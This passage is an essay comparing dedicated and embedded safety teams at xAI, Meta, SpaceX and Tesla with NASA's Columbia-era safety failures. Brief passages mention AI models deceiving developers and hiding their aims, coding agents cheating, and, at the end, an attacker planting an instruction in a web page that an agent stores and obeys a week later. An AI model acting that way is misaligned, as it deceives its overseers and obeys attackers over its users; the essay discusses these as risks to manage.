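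SpaceX's job advertisements go beyond that minimum. *Sr. Flight Reliability Engineer (Starship)* describes a job whose main responsibility is identifying and managing risk. The engineer runs flight readiness reviews and sits in the control room as "the authority for vehicle risk". *Lead Flight Safety Engineer (Starship)* is for someone to lead a group of engineers who study how a rocket's path affects public safety. In August 2026 the company's Environmental Health and Safety team was also hiring an engineer to protect factory workers, as advertised in *Process Safety Engineer (Mechanical)* (2026).

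Musk's claim is therefore false as he wrote it. He may have meant that neither company has a single department to which everyone else hands over responsibility for safety, and the advertisements partly fit that reading, since the Tesla engineer would work closely with the AI, software and hardware teams. But these are dedicated staff by any definition. If Tesla and SpaceX are as safe as Musk believes, they are examples of what companies with safety teams can do. (thezvi disputes the boast about Tesla's cars on the grounds that three chatbots named Mazda as the safest make and a fourth named Volvo, which is not much of a test.)

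SpaceX's record also includes a case where shared responsibility failed. According to Carrier Management (2023), workers at SpaceX's Texas test site had no straps to hold down a load of foam insulation on a truck, so a new employee, Lonnie LeBlanc, sat on it. The wind blew him off and he died of head injuries. Federal inspectors found that SpaceX had failed to protect him from a clear hazard. Several people saw the hazard that night and nobody stopped the truck, though a single death can't show which arrangement is better.

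Musk's AI business still has dedicated staff for some purposes. xAI's *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* (2026), a job advertisement posted in July, is for a manager of analysts who check content moderators' decisions. Candidates need experience of running "alignment" processes, which here presumably means getting moderators in different places to apply the same rules.

### The case for putting safety staff in product teams

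Developers settle many of a model's safety properties during training, when they choose which data to filter out and which answers to reward. A separate team that receives the finished model shortly before release can test it and put filters around it, but it can't easily change what the model has learned. Grok 4.6's built-in refusals of dangerous biology requests are some evidence for placing safety staff inside the training group.

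Embedded staff also work faster, because they see a problem when it appears and can often fix it the same day without arranging a meeting between departments. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus* that Musk gave speed as the reason for the February reorganisation.

Musk's complaint about powerless departments is the hardest part of the argument to answer, and Meta's history supports it. Product teams were free to ignore the Responsible AI team's tool for measuring bias. A company can point to such a team when critics ask about safety, while its engineers carry on as before. Abolishing the team at least ends the pretence, and it might make engineers feel responsible for safety.

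### The case for a separate team

Suppose an engineer in a model-training group finds, four days before a release, that the model gives useful advice about weapons when a user disguises the request as homework. The fix would take two weeks. Even a careful, honest manager who is responsible for the release date will find it easy to conclude that such requests are rare. A reviewer in another department, with no date to meet, would weigh the same evidence differently, and would matter even more if the company needed their approval to release the model.

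Some safety work also doesn't fit in a product group. A study of whether a model would deceive its developers can take months and may produce nothing a customer would notice, so a product manager with a spare engineer will usually find something more urgent for them to do. A separate team also helps outsiders, who need to know whom to hold to account. SpaceX has to tell the government who is responsible for safety on a launch, but xAI's framework of December 2025 assigns AI risks to "risk owners" without naming them.

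### What investigators found at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, which is very close to Musk's claim that safety is everyone's job. The Board found that this was not true in practice. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and because none of the strikes had destroyed one, managers treated them as a maintenance issue. The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia had the right expertise and a good leader. But their mandate was unclear, and they had little direct connection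 to the managers running the mission, who saw no need for the pictures of the wing that would have shown the extent of the damage.

The Board traced this partly to the shuttle programme's managers being responsible for cost and schedule while also controlling the technical requirements and being able to waive them. It recommended that an independent Technical Engineering Authority take over the requirements and waivers. A manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then need permission from someone whose job didn't depend on the launch date. According to Warwick, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The Board had no confidence that other fixes would make the shuttle safer unless NASA changed how it managed safety.

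The Board based part of its case on organisations that already worked this way. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded centre with about 2,200 technical staff, independently checks rockets for the Air Force. The failure rate was 2.9% for launches it had verified and 14.6% for commercial launches. Military and commercial launches may differ in other ways, such as how proven the rockets are, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the checks. The Board also chose organisations with good records, so its examples can't show how often independent authorities fail.

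### A separate safety office that failed

NASA had already tried a separate safety office, and it didn't work. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, a presidential commission recommended an office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA created a headquarters office that July, but the office's head lacked direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes for money.

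Government auditors warned in 1990 that NASA's field centres got most of their safety funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. A 1999 review also found that the safety organisation was not independent enough. By 2003 shuttle managers were in effect buying safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget influenced how much scrutiny it received. One official at the Johnson Space Center held roles at three levels of the agency and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

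The safety staff were also short of information. The Board said they had to either approve the programme's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always knew more. Counting safety staff would not have revealed this problem. NASA had safety staff at every centre, but the manager responsible for the whole shuttle had only one person on their safety staff.

Musk is right that a safety department can reassure outsiders while having no power, as NASA's did for 17 years. But the investigators recommended giving the safety function its own money and authority, and nothing in their findings supports simply making safety everyone's job. They also didn't want a detached office of inspectors. They noted that in the Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who set the technical requirements were responsible for safety, and senior headquarters staff regularly rotated into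 field jobs. That arrangement keeps most of the closeness to the work that embedding offers, without giving project managers the final say on safety.

### How far this applies to AI companies

AI developers face pressure from competitors, as NASA did from its launch schedule. They can also get used to warning signs. Grok's image generator was already complying with requests to undress people in the spring of 2025, months before the scandal. Similarly, foam had been striking NASA's shuttles for years before a strike destroyed one.

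| Arrangement | Where its resources come from | Power over a launch or release |
|---|---|---|
| NASA safety offices, 1986 to 2003 | Largely the programmes they oversaw | Signed the flight certificate, but had no independent power to halt a mission |
| US Navy reactor and submarine safety programmes | Kept separate from programme managers | Control technical requirements and waivers |
| Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI officer, who also runs model development | Unclear whether the director can block a release |
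| xAI's risk owners, December 2025 | No separate budget disclosed | No clear authority over releases |

On paper, both AI companies look more like NASA before Columbia than like the Navy. A separate safety team wouldn't be enough to change that. Devin Kim had already moved to xAI's safety team when the company dismissed him, and the executive who dismissed him was in charge of research as well as safety. A lawsuit reported by Claims Journal alleges that the dismissal was unlawful.

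The comparison with NASA is limited. An independent authority there would have had thousands of written requirements to enforce. AI developers have few agreed standards for what a safe model is and mostly write their own thresholds, so an authority might have little to enforce beyond the company's own commitments. A rocket launch is also a single event that someone can postpone, whereas a company may use a model internally for weeks before release and update it many times afterwards. A team with a veto over releases would miss much of that internal use and updating.

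Ownership is a bigger obstacle at SpaceX. The company told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of directors. A safety office that reported to the board would be independent of product managers, but Musk could replace the directors who protected it. Oversight independent of Musk would have to come from outside the company, as it does for rockets.

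A separate team that checks other people's analysis also needs enough staff to do its own. Three people at xAI could not have done that, and they would have known even less if the company had cut them off from the engineers training Grok. A team that small is probably better off working inside the training group, with guaranteed access to someone senior. The case for a separate team gets stronger as a company grows, and Meta is easily large enough for one.

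### Which work suffers most without a dedicated team

When safety staff are embedded in other teams, the safety work that customers notice survives best. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to stop its coding agents cheating, whether or not it employs any safety researchers. Developers also have a commercial reason to train models to follow instructions and, to a lesser extent, to refuse the most obviously dangerous requests, since a scandal is bad for business. Content safety in China is also secure, because the law requires it.

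Research on deception and loss of control is much more likely to be neglected in a product group. Users won't complain about a model that hides its aims well, and a finding that it does so can only delay the release. Expensive tests of severe misuse, such as uplift studies with volunteers, are likely to be neglected for the same reasons. A product group will put off both kinds of work from one release to the next.

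Assessment of the whole system is also likely to suffer, which people tend to overlook. From 2001 NASA no longer required Boeing, which analysed the shuttle's hazards, to consider the vehicle as a whole. Boeing examined the parts, and the Board found that nobody in the programme's management was responsible for putting the risks together. An AI company can easily have the same problem. One group tests the model, another builds its browser tools, and a third gives it a memory of past conversations. Each group might find its own part acceptable, even though the combination lets an attacker plant an instruction in a web page that the agent stores and obeys a week later.
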